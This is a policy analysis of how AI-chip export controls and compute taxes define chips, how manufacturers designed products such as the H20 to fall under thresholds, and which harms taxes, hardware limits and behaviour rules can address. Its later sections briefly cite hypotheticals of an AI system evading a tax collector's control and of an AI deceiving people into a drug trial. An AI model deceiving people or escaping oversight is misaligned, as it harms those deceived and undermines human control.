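A tax on AI chips, or a limit on who may buy them, has to specify which chips it covers. Legislators can describe particular products, as the US tariff of January 2026 in effect does, but manufacturers can change a product within months. Legislators can also go by what the seller says the chip is for, but this gives sellers some control over whether the law applies to their chips. Most rules instead set a limit on something engineers can measure. Specialisation makes such limits less reliable, because two chips with the same score can do very different amounts of useful work.

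The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) still lists computers by an older measure, "adjusted peak performance", which is based on calculations with the 64-bit numbers that scientists need. AI mostly uses shorter numbers, so Nvidia has given 64-bit circuits less and less room on its chips. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) reports that AMD's best data-centre chip in 2025 was 63 times as fast as Nvidia's at 64 bits, though Nvidia's chips generally have the higher peak speed when makers can choose the precision. A 64-bit limit would therefore be a very poor guide to a chip's AI performance today.

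### Six ways to measure a chip

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Total processing performance (TPP) | Peak speed of arithmetic | Memory, links between chips, and how much of the peak a chip reaches in practice |
| Performance density (TPP per square millimetre) | Small chips that add up to a large one | Fast chips spread over more silicon |
| Memory bandwidth | Speed at writing answers | Chips that hold the model in their own circuits |
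| Interconnect speed | Suitability for large training runs | Inference on a few chips |
| Power draw | Load on the grid | Work done with the power |
| Performance per watt | Energy needed for each task | Total power, and differences between tasks |

Memory matters because a language model works in two stages. It reads a question all at once, which keeps the chip's arithmetic circuits busy. It then writes the answer one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each token, so the arithmetic circuits are idle much of the time. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best chips has doubled every 1.43 years, while memory bandwidth has taken about 3.3 years to double. At those rates, speed grows roughly 130-fold in ten years but bandwidth only eightfold, so TPP increasingly overstates how quickly a chip can generate text.

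TPP also weights each operation by its bit length, so a chip that runs twice as fast at 4 bits as at 8 has the same score at both. If a developer finds that a model works just as well at 4 bits, the chip does twice as much useful work with no change in its score.

A chip's performance per watt depends on which AI model it runs. DataCenterNews Asia Pacific reports Nvidia's claim that its GB300 system does up to 25 times as much work per watt as the previous generation on one model and up to 10 times as much on another. A law that set a minimum performance per watt would have to name the model used to measure it, and developers would have replaced that model before the law took effect.

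### The 2022 rule and the chips that met it

The first US limit on AI chips, in October 2022, required a licence to export a chip to China if its TPP was at least 4,800 and its links to other chips could carry at least 600 gigabytes a second. Link speed matters because developers train large models by splitting the work among thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes limiting links so that large training runs would take about 100 times as long.

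Nvidia's A100 had a TPP of 4,992 and exceeded both the performance and link-speed limits. Nvidia then launched the A800 and H800, which Del Sozzo and colleagues describe as basically identical to the A100 and H100 but with slower links. The new chips were legal because the rule covered only chips that exceeded both limits, so a designer could avoid it by staying under one. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, reportedly trained with a few thousand H800s and rearranged its calculations to make up for the slower links.

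The bureau concluded that chips outside the rule could offer nearly the same training ability as those inside it. In October 2023 it dropped the interconnect speed criterion and added one for performance density. Export Compliance Daily reported officials as saying that the density test would catch the A800 and H800, but dropping the interconnect criterion was enough for that, since the A800 had the same TPP as the A100. The density test was also aimed at buyers who might combine many smaller chips to equal a restricted one.

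| TPP of a data-centre chip | Performance density | Sale to China under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence needed, normally refused |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence needed, normally refused |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Seller must notify the bureau first |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Seller must notify the bureau first |

Chips with a TPP below 4,800 were exempt if they were not designed or marketed for data centres. This spared ordinary graphics cards, but it made the law depend partly on advertising. If two companies sold the same chip, with a TPP of 4,000 and a density of 6.5, the one advertising it to data centres would need a licence under this rule and the one advertising it to gamers would not.

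### Chips built for the 2023 limits

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just under the new thresholds. Its TPP is about 2,370, against a threshold of 2,400, and its density is about 2.9, against a threshold of 3.2. Nvidia kept the memory fast, at about 4 terabytes a second compared with 3.35 for an H100. The H20 was therefore slow at training but good at generating answers. A later US rule restricted high-bandwidth memory, but Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the restriction doesn't apply when a manufacturer packages the memory with a processor.

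*Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* (Ning and Wentzlaff, 2025) examines how much performance chip designers can gain within the limits. Its best lawful designs processed prompts only 4 percent faster than a restricted chip but generated answers 27 percent faster. Processing prompts depends mainly on arithmetic, which the law caps, while generating answers depends mainly on memory, which the law leaves mostly free. The paper also found that adding architectural limits to TPP predicts real performance much better than TPP alone, because performance then varies up to 42 times less among chips that meet the same limit.

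*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes the 2023 definition as a success because smuggling replaced legal workarounds. That is largely true of training chips, but Chinese companies could still legally buy Nvidia's H20 for inference. The H20 was Nvidia's flagship product in China, where the company had revenue of $17.1 billion in its 2025 financial year. Nvidia later introduced another chip to fit the limits, the RTX Pro 6000D, but Chinese regulators told companies to stop buying it, according to Bloomberg's *China Orders Firms to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chip, FT Says* (2025).

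The small-chip problem also partly remains. A chip with a TPP below 1,600 is outside the table at any density, and ten of them match an H100's peak performance. Each needs its own memory and connections, which makes combining them expensive and awkward, but Ansari points out that the export controls contain no way to detect this. The definition has also needed frequent correction. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) fixed errors in the 2023 rules, and the Bureau corrected its list entry for AI chips again in February 2025.

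### Whether specialised chips can make up for older factories

Export limits also cover chipmaking machines, on the theory that the best AI chips need the newest manufacturing processes. Engineers label these processes in nanometres, and smaller numbers mean more transistors in the same space. *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, tests how far a specialised design can compensate for an older process. It compares a simulated 12-nanometre chip called Galileo with Nvidia's A100 (7 nanometres) and H100 (5 nanometres).

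They first estimated how much a newer process helps by itself. Part of a chip's running time goes on waiting for memory, part on arithmetic and part on other delays, and a newer process speeds up each by a different amount:

overall gain = 1 / (memory share ÷ memory gain + arithmetic share ÷ arithmetic gain + delay share ÷ delay gain)

Moving from 12 to 3 nanometres makes arithmetic about 14.5 times as fast, reduces other delays by a factor of about 2.6 and leaves memory speed unchanged. A language model that spends 26 percent of its time on memory, 64 percent on arithmetic and 10 percent on other delays would therefore run 1 / (0.26 + 0.044 + 0.038), or about 2.9, times as fast. Moore's law would suggest an eightfold gain over the same three generations of manufacturing.

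They then ran simulated benchmarks on two versions of Galileo, one sized to match each Nvidia chip. The H100 they used for comparison is a lower-power model, with a TPP below the standard version's 15,800.

| | A100 | G7 (simulated) | H100, low-power | G5 (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 7 nm | 12 nm | 5 nm | 12 nm |
| TPP | 4,992 | 5,184 | 12,100 | 9,440 |
| Performance density | 5.9 | 10.4 | 14.4 | 11.4 |
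| Rated power | 250 W | 200 W | 350 W | 350 W |
| TPP per watt | 20 | 26 | 35 | 27 |
| Training speed | 1 | 2.2 times the A100 | 1 | 1.1 times the H100 |
| Inference speed | 1 | 2.5 times the A100 | 1 | 1.4 times the H100 |

The G7 has almost the same TPP as the A100 but is more than twice as fast, because Galileo wastes less time moving data. If that advantage held for smaller designs, a chip with the H20's TPP could match an A100. Peak performance per watt is also misleading, because it ranks the G5 behind the H100 even though the researchers estimate that the G5 does at least three times as much work for the same energy. That estimate depends on the simulated G5 drawing much less than its rated power. If both chips ran at their full 350 watts, the advantage would shrink to 1.1 to 1.4 times.

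The result is suggestive but not conclusive. Nobody tested a physical Galileo. The researchers modelled single chips instead of the large clusters that train leading models, and the newest chip they considered was the H100, which came out two years before Blackwell. The G5 also did worse than the H100 at training BERT, an early language model whose design is the closest in the tests to today's systems. The researchers attribute this to an 8-bit technique that the G5 could copy. They acknowledge that writing the software for a new design is a major hurdle. Specialisation probably makes limits on manufacturing less effective than they look, but the margin was already small at 5 nanometres.

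### Specialised chips in 2026

A TPP limit easily catches most large specialised chips. Google rates its Ironwood Tensor Processing Unit at 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations a second, a TPP of about 36,900. Amazon rates its Trainium3 at 2,520 trillion, a TPP of about 20,200. Groq, which makes chips only for inference, designed its first one for a 14-nanometre process. The survey *Large Language Model Inference Acceleration* (2024) reports more than 1 trillion operations a second for each of that chip's 725 square millimetres. If these are 8-bit operations, its TPP is at least 5,800, which is above the US limit despite the old process.

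| Chip | TPP | External memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Gigabytes per second for each 1,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Ironwood | 36,900 | 7.4 | 200 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 20,200 | 4.9 | 240 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3.35 | 210 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,370 | 4.0 | 1,690 |
| Groq's first chip | 5,800 or more | None | None |

The chips that Google, Amazon and Nvidia designed for their own customers all have around 200 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth for each 1,000 TPP. The H20 has about eight times as much, because the law restricted its arithmetic performance. Groq's chip has no external memory. It holds the model in about 230 megabytes of fast on-chip memory, so a large model has to be spread over hundreds of chips. A limit on external memory bandwidth would not restrict Groq's chip, even though the chip can generate answers very quickly.

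Cerebras's WSE-3 poses a different problem for the definition of "chip". It is a single piece of silicon 57 times the size of the largest graphics processor, and it draws 15,000 watts. A tax that rose with the power of each chip would treat it as an extreme case, although it draws only about 260 watts per graphics processor's worth of silicon. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists OpenAI's January 2026 deal with Cerebras for 750 megawatts of inference computing, worth over $10 billion. At 15,000 watts each, that is at most 50,000 chips, but they would contain as much silicon as almost 3 million of the largest graphics processors.

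### China's efficiency rules

In March 2025 the Financial Times reported that China had been regulating chips by energy efficiency. Its economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, was advising companies to use chips that met strict efficiency requirements in new or expanded data centres. Nvidia's H20 did not meet the requirements, according to Harici's *Beijing’s energy rules threaten Nvidia H20 chip sales in China*. The rules were not strictly enforced, and some companies put H20s in existing buildings, where they didn't apply.

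The public version is broader. The Chinese government's 2024 action plan for cutting data centres' energy use, *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, requires new sites to use servers that meet national efficiency standards and suggests charging inefficient sites higher electricity prices. It gives no figure for chips. Its numerical limits are on power usage effectiveness (PUE), a site's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A site with 100 megawatts of computing and 20 megawatts of cooling and other overheads has a PUE of 1.2, the most the plan allows at its national hubs. Chips that did half as much work with the same 100 megawatts would leave the PUE at 1.2, so a PUE limit is no substitute for a chip standard.

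China soon moved from standards to more direct methods. In August 2025 Beijing urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). eWeek's *China Blocks Foreign AI Chips in State Data Centers* reports that Beijing later blocked foreign AI chips from state data centres. Semafor's *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills* (2025) describes local governments cutting energy bills by up to half for data centres using Chinese chips.

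China discouraged the H20 for using too much power, then paid companies to use chips that needed more. Zuhair's *China Is Actually Subsidizing Electricity to Cover Up the ‘Terrible’ Power Efficiency* reports that those chips were 30 to 50 percent less efficient than the H20. A chip that is half as efficient uses twice the electricity for the same work, so halving the electricity price keeps the bill the same. Saving energy can't have been the main aim by then. A government can easily use an efficiency standard as a trade barrier by choosing a test that foreign chips fail.

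### Taxing watts and limiting throughput

US export rules limited the throughput of Nvidia's H20 chip, which left much of its silicon drawing power without doing arithmetic. China then rated the chip poorly for energy efficiency. Nvidia responded that export policy should let American companies offer their most energy-efficient products.

The same conflict would arise with a tax on watts. Matching the peak arithmetic of one H100, which draws 700 watts, would take 6.7 H20s at 400 watts each, or about 2,700 watts in total. At Virginia's rate, the tax would be 0.8 cents an hour for the H100 and 2.9 cents for the H20s. A limit on throughput favours the H20, but a tax on watts would be almost four times as high for H20s as for an H100 with the same peak arithmetic.

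The ranking changes if the data centre is mainly used to generate answers, where memory is the bottleneck, so neither measure alone identifies the better chip. One H20 can then do slightly more than one H100 while using 400 watts instead of 700, so its owner would pay about half as much tax for the same work.

A government that taxed both electricity and powerful chips at home would encourage buyers to choose efficient chips with one tax and discourage them with the other. A Blackwell chip draws about 570 fewer watts than the H100s it can replace, which saves its owner about $275 in Virginia's electricity tax over five years of constant use. If the chip costs $30,000, a 1 percent chip tax would add $300 and cancel that saving. The buyer would still save about $2,900 on the electricity itself, at this year's PJM wholesale price. A 25 percent chip tax, or $7,500, would exceed both savings and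 could push buyers back to older hardware.

A country can tax the electricity its data centres use and limit the throughput of the chips it exports without the two policies conflicting, because data centres that pay the tax can still buy the most efficient chips. A conflict arises if it also taxes or limits throughput in the data centres whose energy use it wants to reduce.

### Avoiding the definition, or updating it

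A tax on electricity or receipts doesn't require a definition of an AI chip, so it would treat an H100, a Tensor Processing Unit and a Cerebras wafer the same way. Taxing hardware by price would also avoid the need to measure performance, since buyers pay more for a chip that does more useful work. But Del Sozzo and colleagues found that Nvidia typically publishes no official price for its best data-centre chips. Google and Amazon also design chips for their own data centres, so there may be no sale to tax.

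Export controls still have to define AI chips, because metering electricity in US data centres doesn't keep chips out of China. One way to keep the definition current is to update its limit on total processing performance (TPP) by formula. If the October 2022 limit of 4,800 had doubled every 1.43 years, in line with the growth in Nvidia chips' 16-bit speed, it would be about 35,000 today. The H200, with a TPP of 15,832, would fall below it, while Ironwood and Blackwell would still exceed it.

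Whether the limit should rise depends on its purpose. If the government wants to keep China a fixed distance behind, a rising limit does that and spares companies from restrictions on outdated chips. If it fears what anyone could do with a given amount of computing, a rising limit defeats the purpose, because a faster Nvidia chip doesn't change how much computing is dangerous. Better algorithms would, if anything, justify lowering the limit. A limit tied to the best chip on sale would also let Nvidia loosen its own restriction with each new product. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the best chip available in the United States has 23.6 times the TPP of the H20 but only 3.54 times that of the H200. The decision to allow H200 sales therefore narrowed the gap far more than a formula would have in a year.

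The more promising repair is a combined limit on TPP and memory bandwidth, like the one Ning and Wentzlaff tested. It would have covered the H20, and it can treat gaming chips differently based on how they work instead of how companies advertise them. It would need an additional test for chips like Groq's that hold models in on-chip memory. Either measure should trigger the limit, so that a designer can't escape by weakening just one, as the 2022 rule allowed. Software will still change what a legal chip can do, which is why *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) urges the US government to track how efficiently Chinese developers use the chips they can get.

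## Which harms each kind of policy can reach

Even a perfect legal definition of an AI chip would not settle what the law is for. Responding to Senator Wyden's plan, the Tax Policy Center complained that the debate had jumped to "which tax?" before legislators had decided what they want to accomplish and whether a tax can do it. The complaint applies equally to controls on chips and rules on models. LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a primer for policymakers, starts with the harm and then turns to the policy tools.

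### Three purposes for a tax

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes three possible purposes for an AI tax. A tax can correct a harm by putting a price on the activity that causes it, redistribute money to the people who bear AI's costs, or fund the regulators who oversee the industry.

The appropriate tax base depends on the purpose of the tax. A corrective tax should fall on something that is closely tied to the harm and that the taxpayer can still reduce, such as electricity use. A redistributive tax should fall where the gains end up, such as on unusually high profits, even if it changes nobody's behaviour. A tax to pay for oversight can fall on whatever identifies the companies that need overseeing, such as very large training runs.

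Faivre and Cen would not tax some harms, such as privacy violations and discrimination, because a tax would suggest that a company may do as much of this harm as it can afford.

No single kind of policy deals with all four of the harms below.

| Harm | Compute tax | Hardware control | Behaviour rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A very large training run yields a dangerous ability | Raises money but is too small to deter | Can stop a foreign developer that can't get chips, but not a domestic one | Best fit, if tests find the ability in time |
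| A small, cheap model helps someone do harm | Adds a few dollars | Far below any limit | Laws on the largest models miss it; bans on particular uses reach it |
| Widespread use of AI displaces workers | Can pay for support; slows automation only at very high rates | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| A data centre raises local power prices | Good fit, if the money reaches people's bills | Almost no effect | No effect |

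### A very large training run

Suppose an American developer trains a model with 10²⁷ FLOP and finds that it can break into well-defended company networks. The run would take about 280 million H100-hours at peak speed, which would cost $560 million at $2 an hour. Virginia's electricity tax on the run would be about $2 million, and a 3 percent receipts tax would be $17 million. A company that will spend $560 million won't stop for another $17 million, and it would owe the same tax if the model were harmless.

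The tax also comes due after the computing has happened. In *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, Mowshowitz doubts that a tax collector would halt a dangerous AI system that was making calls to itself without paying the tax.

Export controls could prevent a training run if the developer were in China and couldn't rent or smuggle enough chips. They don't restrict an American developer, which can buy as many chips as it can pay for. They also reduce chip sellers' sales and deny chips to foreign customers with harmless plans.

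Behaviour rules fit best because a test can find the ability. The EU can then order the developer to reduce the risk, while California mostly relies on the developer's promises. Both approaches will miss an ability that testers fail to bring out. The developer pays for the testing, and its customers may wait longer for a useful product. According to an economic model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), audits and fines increase safety spending but cut profits, which might slow the adoption of AI. Subsidies raise both safety spending and profits, but the public pays for them.

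### A small model that helps someone do harm

Suppose a fraudster downloads a free model and retrains it on eight rented H100s for a week so that it writes better scam messages. The rental costs about $2,700, so a 3 percent tax would add $81. The retraining uses about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly 1/2,000 of the EU's threshold. The November rule on remote access lets a data centre rent about 100 times as many chips to Chinese companies without a licence. A threshold low enough to catch the fraudster would also catch thousands of universities and small companies.

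The laws on frontier developers do not cover this case either. A ban on a particular use, such as the EU's ban on sexual images made without consent, applies however small the model is, but the police still have to find the person responsible. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists four factors that determine whether lawsuits or advance rules work better: who knows more about the risk, whether the culprit can pay, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and the cost of running the system. A fraudster will often have no money and may never face a court, so victims bear most of the losses.

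Victims could sue the original developer instead. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that a court could plausibly hold Meta liable if terrorists used a modified version of one of its downloadable models to build a bioweapon. But Weil doesn't think liability could reach less direct harms, such as those from an unsafe product that an American rival rushed out because a free Meta model had helped Chinese developers catch up.

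### AI that displaces workers

Faivre and Cen count the spillover costs of replacing workers as external harms, but not the replacement itself. These costs to other people include weaker spending, more demand for public support and lower payroll tax revenue.

A payroll tax on AI would replace the lost revenue most directly, but nobody can say what an AI system's "pay" is. A tax on unusually high AI profits avoids that problem, though a company with many products would have to report its AI profits separately or put them in a subsidiary. Faivre and Cen also consider taxing companies' use of AI services, which would make replacing people slightly more expensive. The token tax that Irwin and colleagues proposed does the reverse and exempts business use. Taxing business use could lead large companies to build their own AI systems to avoid the tax, unless the government also taxed data centres.

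In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (the answer is not a pause), the blogger felipecalerof proposes a more selective tax, with a rate that rises with a model's capability, on the assumption that weaker models mostly help workers while stronger ones replace them. He considers this assumption uncertain and would introduce the tax only if labour market data supported it. Free downloadable models limit how high the rate can go, because companies would switch to them if the tax got too high.

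A tax to support displaced workers doesn't have to fall on AI. In the Tax Policy Center's budget scenarios, federal debt is lowest when AI displaces workers and the gains go to investors, but it still rises from 101 percent of GDP today to about 126 percent by 2056. If the government taxed those gains at ordinary rates, debt would end up below today's level. This would spread the cost more widely than an AI tax because investors in every industry would pay.

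Neither chip controls nor safety tests would do much about job losses from AI. A model that replaces an accountant can pass every safety test, and companies use it because it can do the job.

### A data centre that raises power prices

An electricity tax comes closest to addressing higher household electricity bills, and a charge on reserved capacity adds protection if a data centre uses less power than it requested. Faivre and Cen report that AEP Ohio told households to expect a $27 increase in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. Ohio's regulators now make large data centres pay for at least 85 percent of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, a rule similar to Virginia's.

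A tax doesn't lower anyone's electricity bill if the state spends the revenue on other things, as Virginia does. Rules on model behaviour don't help, because making a model safer doesn't reduce the electricity it needs. Requiring more efficient chips might not help much, because a company with a fixed grid connection would probably use the saved electricity to do more computing.

### Why a tax on catastrophic risk is hard to set

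*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists taxes on electricity, carbon and FLOP as possible corrective taxes on AI. For catastrophic risk, the tax would have to equal the expected harm, which is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the damage. Suppose a run of 10²⁷ FLOP has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, or $1 for every 10¹⁸ FLOP. At $2 per H100-hour, 10¹⁸ FLOP costs about 56 cents, so the tax would almost triple the price. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the right tax is 1 cent, which adds about 2 percent. Nobody has a reliable way to tell which probability is correct.

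A compute tax set at the true average harm per FLOP would still be the wrong rate for almost every taxpayer, because the harm from a FLOP depends on its use. A tonne of carbon dioxide, by contrast, does the same damage whoever emits it. If a fraudster's model uses 5 × 10²¹ FLOP and costs its victims $1 million, it does $200 of damage per 10¹⁸ FLOP, while a weather forecast using far more computing does none.

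The economist Martin Weitzman worked out in 1974 when a government should limit an activity instead of taxing it. In *Prices vs. Quantities*, the regulator doesn't know exactly what it costs companies to hold back. The advantage of a tax over a limit is roughly:

Δ = σ² × (B″ + C″) / (2 × C″²)

σ² measures how wrong the regulator is likely to be about the cost of a little more caution. C″ is how fast that cost rises as companies become more cautious. B″ is negative and shows how fast the benefit of extra caution falls. If Δ is positive, a tax is better.

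Take σ² = 4 and C″ = 1. If harm grows fairly steadily with the activity, B″ might be −0.5, so Δ is 1 and the tax does better. If harm jumps from small to disastrous past some threshold, B″ might be −3, so Δ is −4 and the limit does better. A tax that is slightly too low could let companies cross the threshold, while a limit keeps them below it even if complying costs more than the regulator expected. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. A government that only offered a price for flights might get too few.

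Most studies of greenhouse gases favour taxes because they assume that the benefits of cutting emissions are proportional to the cuts. *Climate Change Catastrophes* (Pizer, 2002) explains that possible catastrophes undermine this assumption. Catastrophes are also the main worry about the most capable AI models.

The formula contains no term for uncertainty about the benefits, so not knowing how dangerous AI is isn't enough to justify a limit over a tax. The choice depends on how suddenly the danger rises. Uncertainty does matter if cutting back on computing costs developers the most when it is most valuable, because a tax then has the least effect when it is needed most. This could easily happen with AI, since developers would pay the most for computing once their models could greatly speed up research, which is when some people think the risk would be highest.

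Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, reply that Weitzman's result depends on the government charging a single fixed rate. A limit is equivalent to a tax that is zero up to some quantity and prohibitive above it. A tax rate that rises with expected harm does better than a limit because each company can still use what it knows about its own costs. They show that this holds even if the harm is uncertain.

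The case for a compute tax is strong for power demand, where a government can measure the load and estimate what it costs other customers. The case is weaker for AI catastrophes, because no tax schedule based on compute would closely match the danger. A limit on compute has the same defect, so this is mainly a reason to examine the model itself.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Suppose a regulator expects a product to cause $1 billion of harm, while its developer expects $100 million of harm and $300 million in earnings. A tax on the harm that occurs won't stop the release, because the developer expects to pay less in tax than it earns. A tax charged in advance can correct for this, but the government would need to know how much harm the developer expects, and the developer would have a reason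 to lie.

The paper proposes that a regulator either allow a release or require a trial with a limited number of users, then use the results to decide whether to allow a wider release. It compares this with Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026. Its main model assumes that a developer can withdraw its product later, which isn't possible once people have downloaded it.

Lawsuits can't make a company pay $1 trillion that it doesn't have. Weil proposes making the developer pay for the risk of a catastrophe while it still has money, by adding punitive damages when its AI system causes a small harm that could have been a catastrophe. In his example, an AI system deceives 100 people into joining a drug trial, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. If a jury decides that using the system also carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the expected harm is $2 billion,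 so each victim receives another $20 million.

The jury would have to estimate that 0.2 percent, though it would have seen how the system failed. Courts also normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and the method fails if the first serious accident is the catastrophe itself. A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make the leading AI companies jointly liable for any damages the responsible company couldn't pay. Even so, Ramakrishnan (2026) concludes that strong regulation in advance is urgently needed alongside lawsuits.

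### Speed, evidence, checking and gaming

Hardware controls are the quickest policy to introduce where a government already has the legal power to impose them. The November rule on renting chips took effect without a vote in Congress. An electricity tax can be almost as quick. Virginia collected its first payments within three months, while audits in Illinois won't start until 2028. Faivre and Cen count speed among the advantages of taxes because companies already file returns and auditors already check them. This applies to taxes on kilowatt-hours and receipts, but nobody audits tokens yet.

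A tax for raising money needs the least evidence, since legislators only have to choose a rate. A corrective tax needs an estimate of the harm, which is possible for power bills but close to guesswork for catastrophes. Chip controls require a judgment about what a foreign buyer might do. Rules on models need tests or incident reports, and both have gaps. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* points out that Europe's reporting duty depends on the definition of "serious incident", whose scope is unclear.

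Electricity is the easiest to check, followed by chips at the point of sale, and behaviour is the hardest. But a regulator doesn't have to measure risk directly. Weitzman notes that the pollution seeping into the ground from an open-pit mine is hard to measure, while an inspector can see whether the company has installed the right equipment. Similarly, an auditor may not be able to tell how dangerous a model is but can check whether the developer ran its tests and protected the model from theft.

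Companies can game all of these policies. They can design chips to fall just under a limit, build their own data centres to avoid a tax on rented ones, or train a model to do well on a test. Faivre and Cen consider giving tax discounts to companies whose models score well on safety benchmarks, but warn that scores could improve while the risk hardly changed. They also suggest taxing companies that advertise their products as AI, which avoids having to define AI, but many companies would soon stop advertising them that way.

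### Taxes that pay for regulators, and compute as a reason to inspect

Oversight costs little relative to the size of the industry. Faivre and Cen report that Congress gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology at least $55 million for AI research in fiscal 2026, with up to $10 million for its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A charge of 0.056 cents per kilowatt-hour on the roughly 180 TWh that American data centres used in 2024 would have raised about $100 million. That is a twentieth of Virginia's rate and far too low to change behaviour, but it could still pay for oversight. Fees on tobacco companies already help to pay for the Food and Drug Administration's regulation of tobacco.

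Congress would have to reserve the money for oversight, or it could be spent on anything. Virginia gains when data centres use more power, but a regulator would not if the total were fixed and divided among companies by their power use. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) suggests auctioning compute permits instead, weighted by risk, and spending some of the money on audit capacity in emerging economies. But someone would have to choose the weights, which is the same problem as setting a corrective tax.

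Compute is more useful as a reason to inspect a developer than as a measure of harm. LawAI describes interventions at the start of the supply chain as blunter, but bluntness does less damage if the only consequence is an inspection. Suppose a regulator inspects every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and applies strict duties only to models that do well on tests of dangerous abilities. The developer of a harmless model would lose a few weeks of staff time instead of paying a heavy tax or waiting for a licence. Because inspecting a harmless model does little damage, the government can set the threshold low. The EU already does something like this, since developers can contest its presumption about models above its compute threshold. The regulator would still need other ways to find dangerous models below the threshold, such as employee tips and incident reports.

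Rules and lawsuits also work better together. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that neither reduces risk enough alone, because regulators know too little about the risk and companies may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. Weil would require developers to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase, so a developer would have to convince an insurer to cover a model before releasing it. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that ordinary insurance can't handle the most extreme risks and proposes catastrophe bonds to cover them.

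felipecalerof suggests that a government wanting to slow AI down could cap the compute each company uses for research and development each year, with a tax that rises steeply as the company approaches the cap. A separate cap would apply to individual training runs, which by one estimate use only about 10 percent of a company's research compute. Companies with approved plans for managing faster progress would get a higher cap, giving them a commercial reason to invest in safety. felipecalerof admits that a company could split itself in two or label research as customer use. A regulator could compare the declared figures with the chips the company owns, but only if it knew where the chips were and how they were being used.
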